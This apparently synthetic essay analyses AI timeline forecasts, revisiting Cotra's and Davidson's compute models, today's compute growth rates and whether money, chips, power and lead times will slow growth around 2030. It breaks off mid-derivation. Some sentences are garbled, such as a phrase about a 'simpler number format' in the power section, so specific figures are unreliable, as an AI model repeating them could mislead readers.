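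According to Epoch AI's estimates, by 2023 the most expensive training run had already cost more than the $35 million the superforecasters had forecast for 2024, and FLOP per dollar was above their 90% interval. Cotra's forecast of FLOP per dollar was also too low, though her 2022 figure was closer.

### The 2025 update of Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up the research that improves AI. Its milestone is full automation, meaning AI that could perform every task in the economy. With its original settings, the model puts this at around 2040. In 2025 John Crox changed two things in the model.

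The first was the growth of effective compute, which Crox raised from about 2.5x a year in the original to about 12x, using Epoch AI's data. The model has no direct setting for algorithmic progress. Progress depends instead on the growth of research inputs, with each doubling of inputs giving 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Crox therefore set input growth to 2.4x a year, which makes efficiency grow about 3x a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

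The second was the requirement, which he cut by 3.7 OOM, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 used about 10^27 effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's central estimate was that going from 1% to 100% takes 6 OOM, and Crox worked upwards from there. He admitted that the 2.5% is hard to ground empirically.

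The table sets the model's dates beside plain division, which starts from 10^27 FLOP at the beginning of 2025.

| Growth a year | Requirement (FLOP) | Davidson's model | Plain division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 10^36 | about 2040 | 2047 |
| 12x | 10^36 | late 2034 | 2033 |
| 2.5x | 2 × 10^32 | 2032 | 2038 |
| 12x | 2 × 10^32 | late 2028 | late 2029 |

In the model, faster growth alone saves about five years and the lower requirement alone saves eight. Together they save less than the sum, because the wait is the gap in OOMs multiplied by the years each OOM takes. Removing 3.7 OOM saves 9.3 years when each takes 2.5 years, but only 3.4 years when each takes eleven months. Adding the separate savings would give late 2026, two years earlier than the model does with both changes. In the plain-division column, the separate savings add up to 23.6 years, which is longer than the original wait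 of 22.6.

The model's dates differ from those given by simple division partly because its growth speeds up as AI takes over research tasks and attracts investment. This matters most in the rows where growth starts slowly. The model also limits the share of the world's AI chips that one training run can use, and Crox entered the new growth figures conservatively. These two choices may be why the model's date in the second row is later than the one from division.

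### Was algorithmic progress to blame?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2026 that the forecast had many sound premises but a median that now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. He says Cotra and Davidson assumed algorithms improved by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. He says they also left out longer training runs, but were close on spending and on FLOP per dollar.

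Cotra based her rate on Hernandez and Brown's image-classification data, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't optimise directly for a model nobody has trained as they can for a narrow benchmark, and because such a model might need progress on several separate problems. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main component. Alexander replies that AlexNet was an easy task with little left to improve, and that efficiency rises much faster on hard tasks.

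The image-classification data gave a halving time of 16 months, or 0.23 OOM a year. Cotra lengthened it to three years, or 0.10 OOM a year. Measured against 3x a year, or 0.48 OOM, about a third of the shortfall came from her adjustment and two-thirds from the data.

Alexander's figure for the old growth assumption is too high, however. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year and that it actually grew 10.7x. Crox gives about 2.5x for Davidson's original model, and Cotra's inputs from 2025 give about 2.4x. Alexander gets 10.7x by multiplying Epoch AI's figure for growth in physical compute, which is also 3.6x, by 3.0x for algorithms, so he most likely used the physical compute figure for the old assumption by mistake.

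The correction weakens his diagnosis. Raising algorithmic progress from 1.3x to 3.0x a year adds 0.36 OOM a year, which is 77% of the increase from 3.6x to 10.7x but only 58% of the increase from 2.5x to 10.7x. Algorithmic progress is still the largest single error, and faster growth in physical compute accounts for the rest.

Alexander also says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. With Cotra's inputs, that depends on her ceiling on algorithmic progress. At 3x a year, progress reaches the ceiling of 3 OOM by 2031, and the medium-horizon date moves only from 2048 to 2043. Without the ceiling, it moves to 2035.

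He cites Crox's date of 2030 as the result of putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model. But faster growth alone gave a date of late 2034, and the rest of the shift came from the lower compute requirement. Crox attributes about half of the change to the growth figures.

A reply titled *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* attributes much of the speed-up to test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering a question. It argues that GPT-5 used at most about 1 OOM more training compute than GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each added 2 OOM, so something other than larger training runs must have driven progress. The evidence is thin, since the GPT-5 figure comes from an answer by the chatbot Claude. A commenter on the reply estimates that test-time compute gave about two years of progress almost for free, but that it soon costs more than hiring people. If so,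 test-time compute shifts the dates by a couple of years, which is small compared with the error in growth.

Cotra's forecast was also too confident because it used single values for growth. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who objected that Cotra treated the halving times of price and algorithmic efficiency as fixed numbers instead of distributions. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts.

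### Does the forecast rest on Moore's law?

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model essentially reduced to one assumption, that Moore's law continues indefinitely. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people often use the term for falling compute prices in general. Nostalgebraist reasoned that if prices keep falling, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of compute, even enough to simulate evolution.

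Alexander replies that the forecast has many background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth first, and is useful once they are accepted. He adds that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. But he credits Nostalgebraist with noticing that a complicated model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. Nostalgebraist had briefly mentioned algorithmic progress as an example.

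With Cotra's original inputs, the objection is largely right. Falling compute prices account for about a third of growth before spending reaches the cap, half afterwards, and 90% once algorithmic progress has also stopped. If compute prices had stayed at their 2025 level, the path would reach only about 10^33 FLOP by 2100, 1.5 orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon requirement.

Falling compute prices matter much less when compute grows faster. At 10.7x a year, compute takes 7.7 years to grow by the 7.9 OOM between Cotra's 2025 starting point and the medium-horizon requirement. Without the 35% annual improvement in FLOP per dollar that Crox assumed, it would take 8.8 years.

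## How fast is compute growing now, and will it slow around 2030?

The growth rate of 10.7x a year is an average over recent years. It will last only if budgets, chip supply and research effort keep growing as they have. Many forecasters expect growth in at least one of them to slow around the end of the decade.

### Training runs, total compute and spending

"Compute growth" can mean growth in the largest training runs, in the world's supply of AI chips, or in company spending on those chips. These growth rates differ enough to change a forecast.

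| Quantity | Growth per year | Years per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5x | 1.4 |
| All AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3x | 1.9 |
| All AI computing capacity, latest year | 2.6x | 2.4 |
| Capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 2.5 |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5x | 1.8 |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 1.7x | 4.3 |

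All six growth rates come from Epoch AI, the most recent from November 2026, and they are roughly consistent. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49x per year. Multiplying this by the 3.5x growth in training costs gives 5.2x, close to the measured growth of training runs. Multiplying it by the 1.7x growth in capital spending gives 2.5x, which matches the growth in chip sales. Training runs have grown faster than the chip supply because developers have raised spending on single runs much faster than cloud companies have raised overall spending.

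Epoch AI's 90% interval for the 5x figure is 4x to 6x per year, or 1.3 to 1.7 years per OOM. The largest training run in its data is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, 2.3 years after GPT-4, and trained it with 25 times as much compute, which works out to 1.7 years per OOM.

There seems to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that data on closed models are already thin after early 2025. The 5x trend therefore describes 2020 to 2025, and growth may have slowed since. In a 2025 podcast with Sevilla, a colleague at Epoch AI, Edelman said the true rate was probably already below 5x. 80,000 Hours also reports somewhat slower growth in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have moved compute to reinforcement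 learning, which strengthens whatever reasoning led a model to a correct answer and now takes most of the training compute.

The leading companies at least have the chips to continue. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year, and expects similar growth in 2026.

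The world's total AI compute can grow at a different rate from chip sales, because each year's sales add to the capacity that already exists. Total compute tripled in 2025, so if it was one unit at the end of 2024, manufacturers added two units in 2025. If additions grow 2.5x a year, they add five units in 2026, which takes the total from three to eight, or 2.7x. In 2027 they add 12.5, and the total grows 2.6x. The total's growth rate is still falling towards that of sales after a surge in 2023, when new capacity grew roughly 6x.

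Epoch AI finds some evidence that sales growth has slowed since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. However, the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### How much does algorithmic progress add?

80,000 Hours bases its figure of 3x a year on the compute needed for a given level of performance falling tenfold every two years. One of its examples is DeepSeek-V3, which appeared about two years after GPT-4 and was about 10x more efficient. Its final training run cost about $6 million, compared with perhaps $40 million for GPT-4, though greater efficiency explains only part of that saving.

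That example measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Catch-up may be faster than frontier progress, because later developers know what works and can train on the output of better models. A forecast of when anyone first reaches AGI needs the frontier rate. A catch-up rate of 16x or even 60x a year could help estimate how quickly other developers would follow, but using it to forecast the first arrival would give a date that is too early.

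Even without this confusion, the uncertainty is wide, as Epoch AI's interval of 2x to 50x showed. The table shows the effect of a range of assumed rates, first with training compute growing 5x a year and then 1.5x a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Years per OOM, compute at 5x | Years per OOM, compute at 1.5x |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 3x | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| 6x | 0.68 | 1.05 |
| 10x | 0.59 | 0.85 |
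| 16x (catch-up) | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 60x (catch-up) | 0.40 | 0.51 |

At today's growth in training compute, assuming algorithmic progress of 6x per year instead of 3x shortens the time per OOM by two months. If compute growth slows to 1.5x per year, the same change shortens it by nearly six months, so uncertainty about algorithmic progress matters more after a slowdown.

The right-hand column is optimistic, though, because algorithmic progress also has limits. Each discovery tends to make the next one harder, so keeping progress steady requires an exponentially growing research workforce. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by March 2025. Two more tenfold increases at that pace would take it to 300,000 in the early 2030s. Not all of these people are researchers, but the supply of talented researchers can't grow that fast for long. 80,000 Hours expects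 workforce growth to continue until the end of the decade and then slow, unless AI can take over enough of the research.

### Can training runs keep outgrowing the chip supply?

A training run can grow faster than the chip supply only by lasting longer or by using a larger share of the chips. *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that a single frontier run uses only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chip capacity while it lasts. If runs stop getting longer and total capacity grows 2.6x a year, the largest run would have to increase its share 1.9x a year to keep growing 5x a year. After three and a half years, it would use a quarter of all the AI chips in the world.

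Developers face the same limit on their total compute, which also covers experiments and running models for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers a case where they start at 20% and grow 4x a year while the world total grows 3x. Their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. Several developers are competing for the same chips, so they would reach the limit sooner.

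This makes a slowdown likely even if nothing goes wrong in the chip industry. Once the leading developers have most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply, which at the latest rate takes 2.4 years per order of magnitude.

### Money

Avoiding that would require total supply to grow faster, which would be very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. It already takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. As of June 2026, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Beyond that point, they have to borrow, issue shares or draw on their savings to spend more.

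If chips improve 49% a year, spending must rise 2.7x a year for the compute supply to grow 4x. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world output. Anything close to that seems impossible unless AI is already greatly speeding up economic growth.

Investors are also unlikely to commit so much at once. Epoch AI recalls that investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Increasing compute a thousandfold in one step could be a ruinous mistake, so investors prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase and see the returns before deciding on the next.

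Compute would keep growing even if budgets stayed flat. In the earlier example, if spending stays at its 2026 level, chips improve 30% a year and none wear out, total capacity grows 1.8x in 2027, 1.6x in 2028 and 1.5x in 2029, because each year's new chips add to the old ones.

Revenue growth is the best reason to expect spending on compute to keep rising. Leading AI companies together earn about $100 billion a year, according to 80,000 Hours, and their revenue growth has sped up from 3x in 2024 to 4.7x in 2025 and 5.5x so far in 2026. Revenue would pass $1 trillion in early 2028 if it kept growing 5.5x a year, or in late 2028 at 3x a year. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. On these figures, money doesn't look likely to be the main limit on compute growth before about 2028. After that, spending depends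 on whether revenue keeps multiplying, which it probably won't if models stop improving or cheap open models take the profits.

### Chip factories and lithography machines

Even with unlimited money, chip companies need factories to make more chips. Only TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the leading AI chips. Until recently, most of its advanced production went into mobile phones, so AI chip production could grow much faster than total chip production by displacing other products. 80,000 Hours says that AI chips now take about half of the most advanced capacity. One more doubling, which is 0.3 OOM, would use up the rest. After that, growth would depend on new factories, which need lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines.

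80,000 Hours says in its October 2026 update that ASML, at full capacity, might make only enough machines to raise world chip production by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve 30% a year, computing power grows 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56x a year, which 80,000 Hours rounds to 1.5x. At the rounded rate, each OOM takes 5.7 years instead of 5.2.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, gives a similar rate. In it, growth in global AI compute slows from 3.4x a year in the past to 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031. These figures measure compute in gigawatts, so they exclude improvements in compute per watt. If those improvements continue at their historical rate of 1.28x a year, compute would still be growing 1.6x a year in 2031, or one OOM every 4.9 years.

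The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both calculations use estimates by Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, and draw on the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If Patel is wrong about ASML, both calculations are probably wrong.

The lithography limit is also looser than a 1.25x growth rate suggests. Europe 2031 assumes about 700 of the most advanced machines by 2031, which could in theory make 780 to 870 GW of AI chips from 2026 onwards. It forecasts only about 370 GW, because other steps such as memory and packaging limit production and some machines make other chips. Still, using every machine for AI would only slightly more than double the total, a one-time gain of about a third of an OOM.

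The figure of 1.5x a year also describes growth in production, and growth in total capacity would take several years to slow that far. In the earlier example, if additions grow 2.5x a year through 2028 and 1.56x a year after that, total capacity still grows 1.9x in 2029, 1.8x in 2030 and 1.7x in 2031. A forecaster who assumes that compute grows 1.5x a year from the start of 2029 is therefore too pessimistic about the first few years after that, even if 80,000 Hours is right about the machines.

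A war over Taiwan would be much worse than any of this. It would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and stop the supply of new AI chips, perhaps for a couple of years. As of February 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030, according to 80,000 Hours.

### Power

In 2024, Epoch AI studied what would limit the largest training runs by 2030 and found that power would probably be the first constraint. Its estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to do 4 times as much computation per watt by 2030, a simpler number format to double that, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW.

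This calculation assumes that training runs get longer. If they stay at their 2024 length, the same training would need about 17 GW. Epoch AI estimates that by 2030 a single site might get 2 to 5 GW, while a network of data centres across the United States might give one developer 2 to 45 GW. A 17 GW run would therefore have to be spread over many sites.

AI's total demand for electricity is also growing. 80,000 Hours estimates that, at current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and that another tenfold increase would take that to 40%. The United States could build enough power plants to meet that demand, but construction takes years, and permits or a shortage of skilled workers could delay it.

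However, power is probably easier to buy than chips. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the normal price. Epoch AI expected the infrastructure to power a large run to cost about 40% as much as the chips. It also thought developers could expand supply with gas or solar plants within three to five years of deciding to.

The same study considered two other physical limits. The stock of training data would allow runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP by 2030. Data looks like less of a problem now than it did in 2024, because reinforcement learning lets models generate much of their own training material. The other limit is time. Training steps have to happen in order, and delays in passing data between chips set a minimum time for each step. The resulting cap on runs would be at least 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

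### Training runs that stop getting longer

Growth in training compute should also slow once training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates by how much. The compute used to train frontier models has grown 4.8x a year since 2020, but it would have grown 3.2x a year if each model had trained for exactly one year on the hardware it actually used. At the slower rate, each OOM would take 2.0 years instead of 1.5.

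The second trend is uncertain. It rests on 19 models, and the 90% interval runs from 2.3x to 4.3x, or from 2.8 to 1.6 years per OOM. If runs keep lengthening, Epoch AI expects them to reach a full year around March 2029. (It gives two 90% intervals for that date, one from 2026 to 2036 and one from early 2028 to late 2030.)

Runs may never get that long. Edelman thinks three to six months is reasonable, because developers have to prepare a model for customers after its main training and don't want to start that work late. Epoch AI also cites reports that frontier runs have already settled at around two months. If so, this part of the slowdown has already begun instead of starting in 2029, and the 5x trend since 2020 overstates current growth unless developers have compensated with more chips.

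For a while, developers can train on more chips instead of training for longer, since they often use only part of a cluster. But they have room to do this because training runs use a small share of the world's chips, as discussed above. Any of that room they use now won't be available later.

### Lead times

Larger projects also take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long developers have to wait at each level of investment.

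| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

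The lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to between four and five years at $300 billion, which is four orders of magnitude more. Epoch AI's rule is therefore that every tenfold increase in compute adds about one year of lead time.

It applied this rule to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

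The delay is about five years, even though growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is only 1.8 OOM and adds less than two years to the lead time itself. Investors want to see the returns from one round of construction before they pay for the next, so the delays from each round add up. A simple calculation gives roughly the same total. Suppose each 2.2x increase would take one year if lead times stayed the same. Reaching $1 trillion then takes 5.3 rounds. The extra lead time grows from zero in the first round to 1.8 years in the last, an average of 0.9 years, and 5.3 × 0.9 is 4.8 years. By the end, a 2.2x increase takes 2.8 years, and OpenAI's compute is growing only 1.3x a year in dollars.

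The result is sensitive to the rule, and Epoch AI isn't consistent about it. Later in the same analysis, it says lead times might plausibly increase by "4 months instead of 8 months" for each tenfold increase. In the simple calculation, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2033 if the increase is 8 months, and around late 2031 if it is 4.

Some evidence since then suggests shorter lead times. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Hyperion, a very large Meta data centre, in late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026, it expected Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028. OpenAI's spending on compute has also grown faster than 2.2x. xAI had already built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal.

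Hyperion would still fall behind the trend. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest one in November 2026 was equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, so the largest would reach 6 million by January 2028 if the trend held. Unless someone is building a larger site that isn't publicly known, growth at single sites is slowing.

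Lead times affect a developer's total compute before they affect its training runs, because the developer can use a larger share of its chips for training. In 2025, Epoch AI thought that developers could keep training compute growing 5x a year this way for another one or two years, until 2026 or 2027.

### What growth do the optimistic forecasts need?

Epoch AI has published both the lead-time argument and the most detailed case that growth can continue. *AI in 2030* forecasts that training compute will keep growing 4x to 5x a year until 2030, when the largest run would use about 10^29 FLOP. Its main argument is that companies have already committed the money for clusters up to 2028, and that revenue could justify the spending after that. The 2024 study estimated that runs about twice that size, 2 × 10^29 FLOP, would be feasible by the end of the decade.

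Reaching these totals requires slower growth than 4x to 5x a year. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025. Growing from there to 10^29 by the end of 2030 takes 2.6x a year, and growing to 2 × 10^29 takes 3x. Sevilla and Edelman's forecast of a 10^29 FLOP run by 2030 is therefore consistent with their expectation that growth will fall to between 2.5x and 3x a year. At those rates, an OOM takes 2.1 to 2.5 years.

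Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would instead lead to a training run of about 3 × 10^30 FLOP by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's highest estimate of what US power would allow was 2 × 10^30 FLOP, and its central estimate for chips was 9 × 10^29. The feasibility study is good evidence against a sudden stop in growth before 2030, but it doesn't support 5x growth through the end of that year.

Compute growth after 2030 depends more on revenue. 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that growth slows after 2028, but it also argues against its own calculation. TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on factories and equipment in the past five years. If AI were earning trillions of dollars a year and a shortage of lithography machines were limiting it, customers could pay for a much larger expansion at both TSMC and ASML.

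That seems right about the long run, but such an expansion would probably come too late to prevent a slowdown around 2030. An advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build, so even if revenue passes $1 trillion in 2028 and chip makers respond at once, the extra chips would not arrive until 2032 or 2033. Companies that believe the revenue forecasts could order earlier, and AI might speed up construction. If neither happens, growth in training compute could drop towards 2x a year or less around 2030 and pick up again a few years later.

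## How much later does a slowdown make the dates?

A slowdown delays only the milestones that compute has not reached when the slowdown begins. The delay depends on how many OOM remain at that point and how much longer each one takes as a result.

### Four fast years, then slow growth

Suppose effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year from the start of 2027 to the start of 2031, and by 0.2 OOM a year after that. This path is illustrative, not a forecast. The fast rate, 10x a year, is close to recent growth. The slow rate, 1.6x a year, is about the growth in physical compute that a shortage of lithography machines would allow. The change comes around the time limits on money, chips and construction could slow growth.

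| Gap at the start of 2027 (OOM) | Arrival without a slowdown | Arrival with the slowdown | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2030 | 2030 | 0 |
| 4 | 2031 | 2031 | 0 |
| 5 | 2032 | 2036 | 4 |
| 6 | 2033 | 2041 | 8 |
| 8 | 2035 | 2051 | 16 |

All the dates are starts of years. By 2031 compute has grown by 4 OOM, and from then on each OOM takes five years instead of one, so each OOM beyond the fourth adds four years of delay. More generally, let L be the growth in OOM before the slowdown, and let growth fall from a to b OOM a year. Any gap G larger than L then closes late by

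delay = (G − L) × (1/b − 1/a).

The dates depend heavily on when the slowdown starts. If fast growth lasted one more year, until the start of 2032, compute would close a gap of 6 OOM in 2037 instead of 2041. One year of fast growth adds as many OOMs as five years of slow growth, so extending it by a year brings every later date forward by four years.

The delay also depends on the slow rate, and 0.2 OOM a year is pessimistic because it leaves almost no room for algorithmic progress. Suppose physical compute grows 1.5x a year after 2031 but algorithms keep improving 3x a year. Effective compute then grows by 0.65 OOM a year and closes the 6 OOM gap in early 2034, only a year late. If algorithmic progress drops to 1.7x a year, the gap closes in late 2035. A delay of eight years requires algorithmic progress to nearly stop, or physical compute to stall.

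The sudden drop in growth in 2031 is also unrealistic. If growth instead fell in a straight line from 1 OOM a year at the start of 2031 to 0.2 at the start of 2034, compute would grow by 1.8 OOM over those three years instead of 0.6, and the 6 OOM gap would close at the start of 2035. The three-year taper removes six of the eight years of delay because the extra 1.2 OOM would have taken six years at 0.2 OOM a year.

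### The late side of the distribution

The earlier requirement distribution, with a mean gap of 6 OOM and a standard deviation of 2, gives these dates on the two paths.

| | Gap (OOM) | Without a slowdown | With the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 3.4 | mid-2030 | mid-2030 |
| Median | 6 | start of 2033 | start of 2041 |
| 90th percentile | 8.6 | mid-2035 | late 2053 |

The slowdown widens the 80% interval from about 5 years to about 23 by making its late end later. The early end doesn't move because compute passes 3.4 OOM before the slowdown begins.

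The chance of arrival by the start of 2035 falls from 84% to 27%. About 16% of the probability lies before the slowdown and keeps its dates, while compute takes decades to work through the rest. (The sudden drop in growth can also give the distribution two peaks.)

### How long would the next 2,000-fold increase take?

Vladimir Nesov did a similar calculation for physical compute in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He started from the chip clusters that developers had used, or were building, to train their largest models.

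| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP/s) | Training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100 chips | 7 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100 chips | 10^20 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | a system costing $140 billion | 1.5 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^28 |

The speed of these systems grows about 3.55x a year, or 2,000-fold over the six years, while their cost grows 2.35x a year. Nesov considered $140 billion for the 2028 system borderline plausible, but the same trend leads to $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become a huge commercial success by then. If budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as the price-performance of hardware improves, about 1.4x a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase (3.3 OOM) takes about 22 years, until 2050.

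Nesov moved that date to about 2045 in the discussion below his post, because AI companies would get richer over two decades even without a breakthrough. He compared the largest projects of the dot-com bubble, which cost $19 to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, with the roughly $80 billion a year that the biggest technology companies could spend 25 years later. With a similar rise, spending would grow about 1.1x a year, so compute would grow about 1.55x a year. A commenter calculated almost the same rate from chip production growing 1.3x a year and chip performance growing 1.2x. An OOM takes a little over five years at that rate, about as long as in the worked path.

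Cheaper chips wouldn't make much difference. Nesov estimated that profit margins make up at most 60% of the cost of a training system, and that eliminating them would save less than three of the 22 years. Another commenter pointed out that chip makers need growing research budgets to keep improving their products, and those budgets would level off along with sales. In that case, even 1.4x a year is too optimistic.

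The second 2,000-fold increase might also be less useful than the first. Nesov calculated that the 2028 model would ideally train on 1,400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) if it were sparse, meaning that only a small part of the network handles each token. The largest datasets developers had disclosed at the time held about 40 trillion. Repeating the data helps up to a point, and so does text that models generate during reinforcement learning. But if a shortage of data makes each OOM less useful, counting OOMs understates the delay.

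However, progress in capabilities should slow later than compute growth does. One commenter guessed that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use much larger clusters, and algorithmic progress would fade slowly. This would act like the taper in the worked path.

So far, Nesov's hardware estimate has held up. He estimated that a 2026 system would be equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, and the largest data centre in November 2026 was equivalent to 1.5 million. His assumption about money looks weaker. He assumed a leading company could earn around $100 billion a year from AI that was only mildly useful. The leading companies together already earn about that much, and their revenue is multiplying each year, so budgets could keep rising after 2028. Nesov didn't particularly expect the long slowdown,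 but he couldn't rule it out.

### An uncertain slowdown date

Both calculations assume a fixed date for the slowdown. In 2022, Epoch AI varied that date across 10,000 simulated compute paths. Training compute had been doubling every six months since about 2010, and before that roughly every 20 months, in line with Moore's law. Epoch AI assumed that growth would eventually return to the slower rate because spending couldn't grow faster than the economy forever.

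Epoch AI considered three cases for how long the fast trend could last. It could last about 8 more years if computation took 12 years to get one OOM cheaper, 12 more years if that took 7 years, and 18 more if it took 4. Epoch AI gave these cases weights of 75%, 20% and 5%, so most of the weight fell on a slowdown around 2030. In each simulated path, growth moved gradually from the fast rate to the slow one, with the reversion date near the middle of the change.

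Epoch AI compared the paths with Cotra's six biological anchors and left out algorithmic progress entirely.

| Cotra's requirement | Date compute reaches it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | August 2030 | January 2029 to May 2038 |
| Median (10^34.4 FLOP) | August 2046 | June 2039 to July 2060 |
| Highest | May 2072 | January 2057 to June 2089 |

Each row has a fixed requirement, so all of the spread comes from uncertainty about growth. For the median requirement, the interval extends seven years before the central date and fourteen after it. The interval for the lowest requirement is even more lopsided, because compute would reach it around 2030 on the fast trend and only an early slowdown could delay it much. If compute kept doubling every six months from the level Epoch AI projected for 2025, it would reach the median requirement in early 2039, so the slowdown delays the central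 date for that requirement by about seven years.

The early part of the projection was too low. Epoch AI projected that the largest training run in 2025 would use 10^25.9 FLOP, with an upper end of 10^26.1. Grok 4 used about 10^26.7, roughly six times (0.8 OOM above) the central projection. Nesov estimates that developers had already passed the upper end in 2024. Part of the error arose because compute grew about 5x a year instead of 4x. Raising the whole path by 0.8 OOM would move the median date about three years earlier.

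The assumption that growth would slow again has held up better. Training compute was still growing fast in 2025, as most of the simulated paths implied, and a slowdown around 2030 remains plausible. Doubling every 20 months is 1.5x a year, the same rate 80,000 Hours later derived from the supply of lithography machines. Epoch AI called the results projections rather than predictions. They leave out algorithmic progress, so their dates are much too late to use as forecasts of TAI.

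### From compute to the length of tasks

A delay in compute matters because it delays AI capabilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay in capabilities using a measure called the time horizon.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure. It uses more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a horizon measures the difficulty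 of tasks, not how long a model works. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model. It also found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3x a year. OpenAI's compute for research and development had also grown at a steady exponential rate over roughly the same period.

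Whitfill and colleagues' model connects the two trends. Let Y be the 50% horizon, C the compute of a training run, and A the multiplier from algorithmic progress. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C).

They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ is the return on experimental compute, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can only stay constant if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires

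growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

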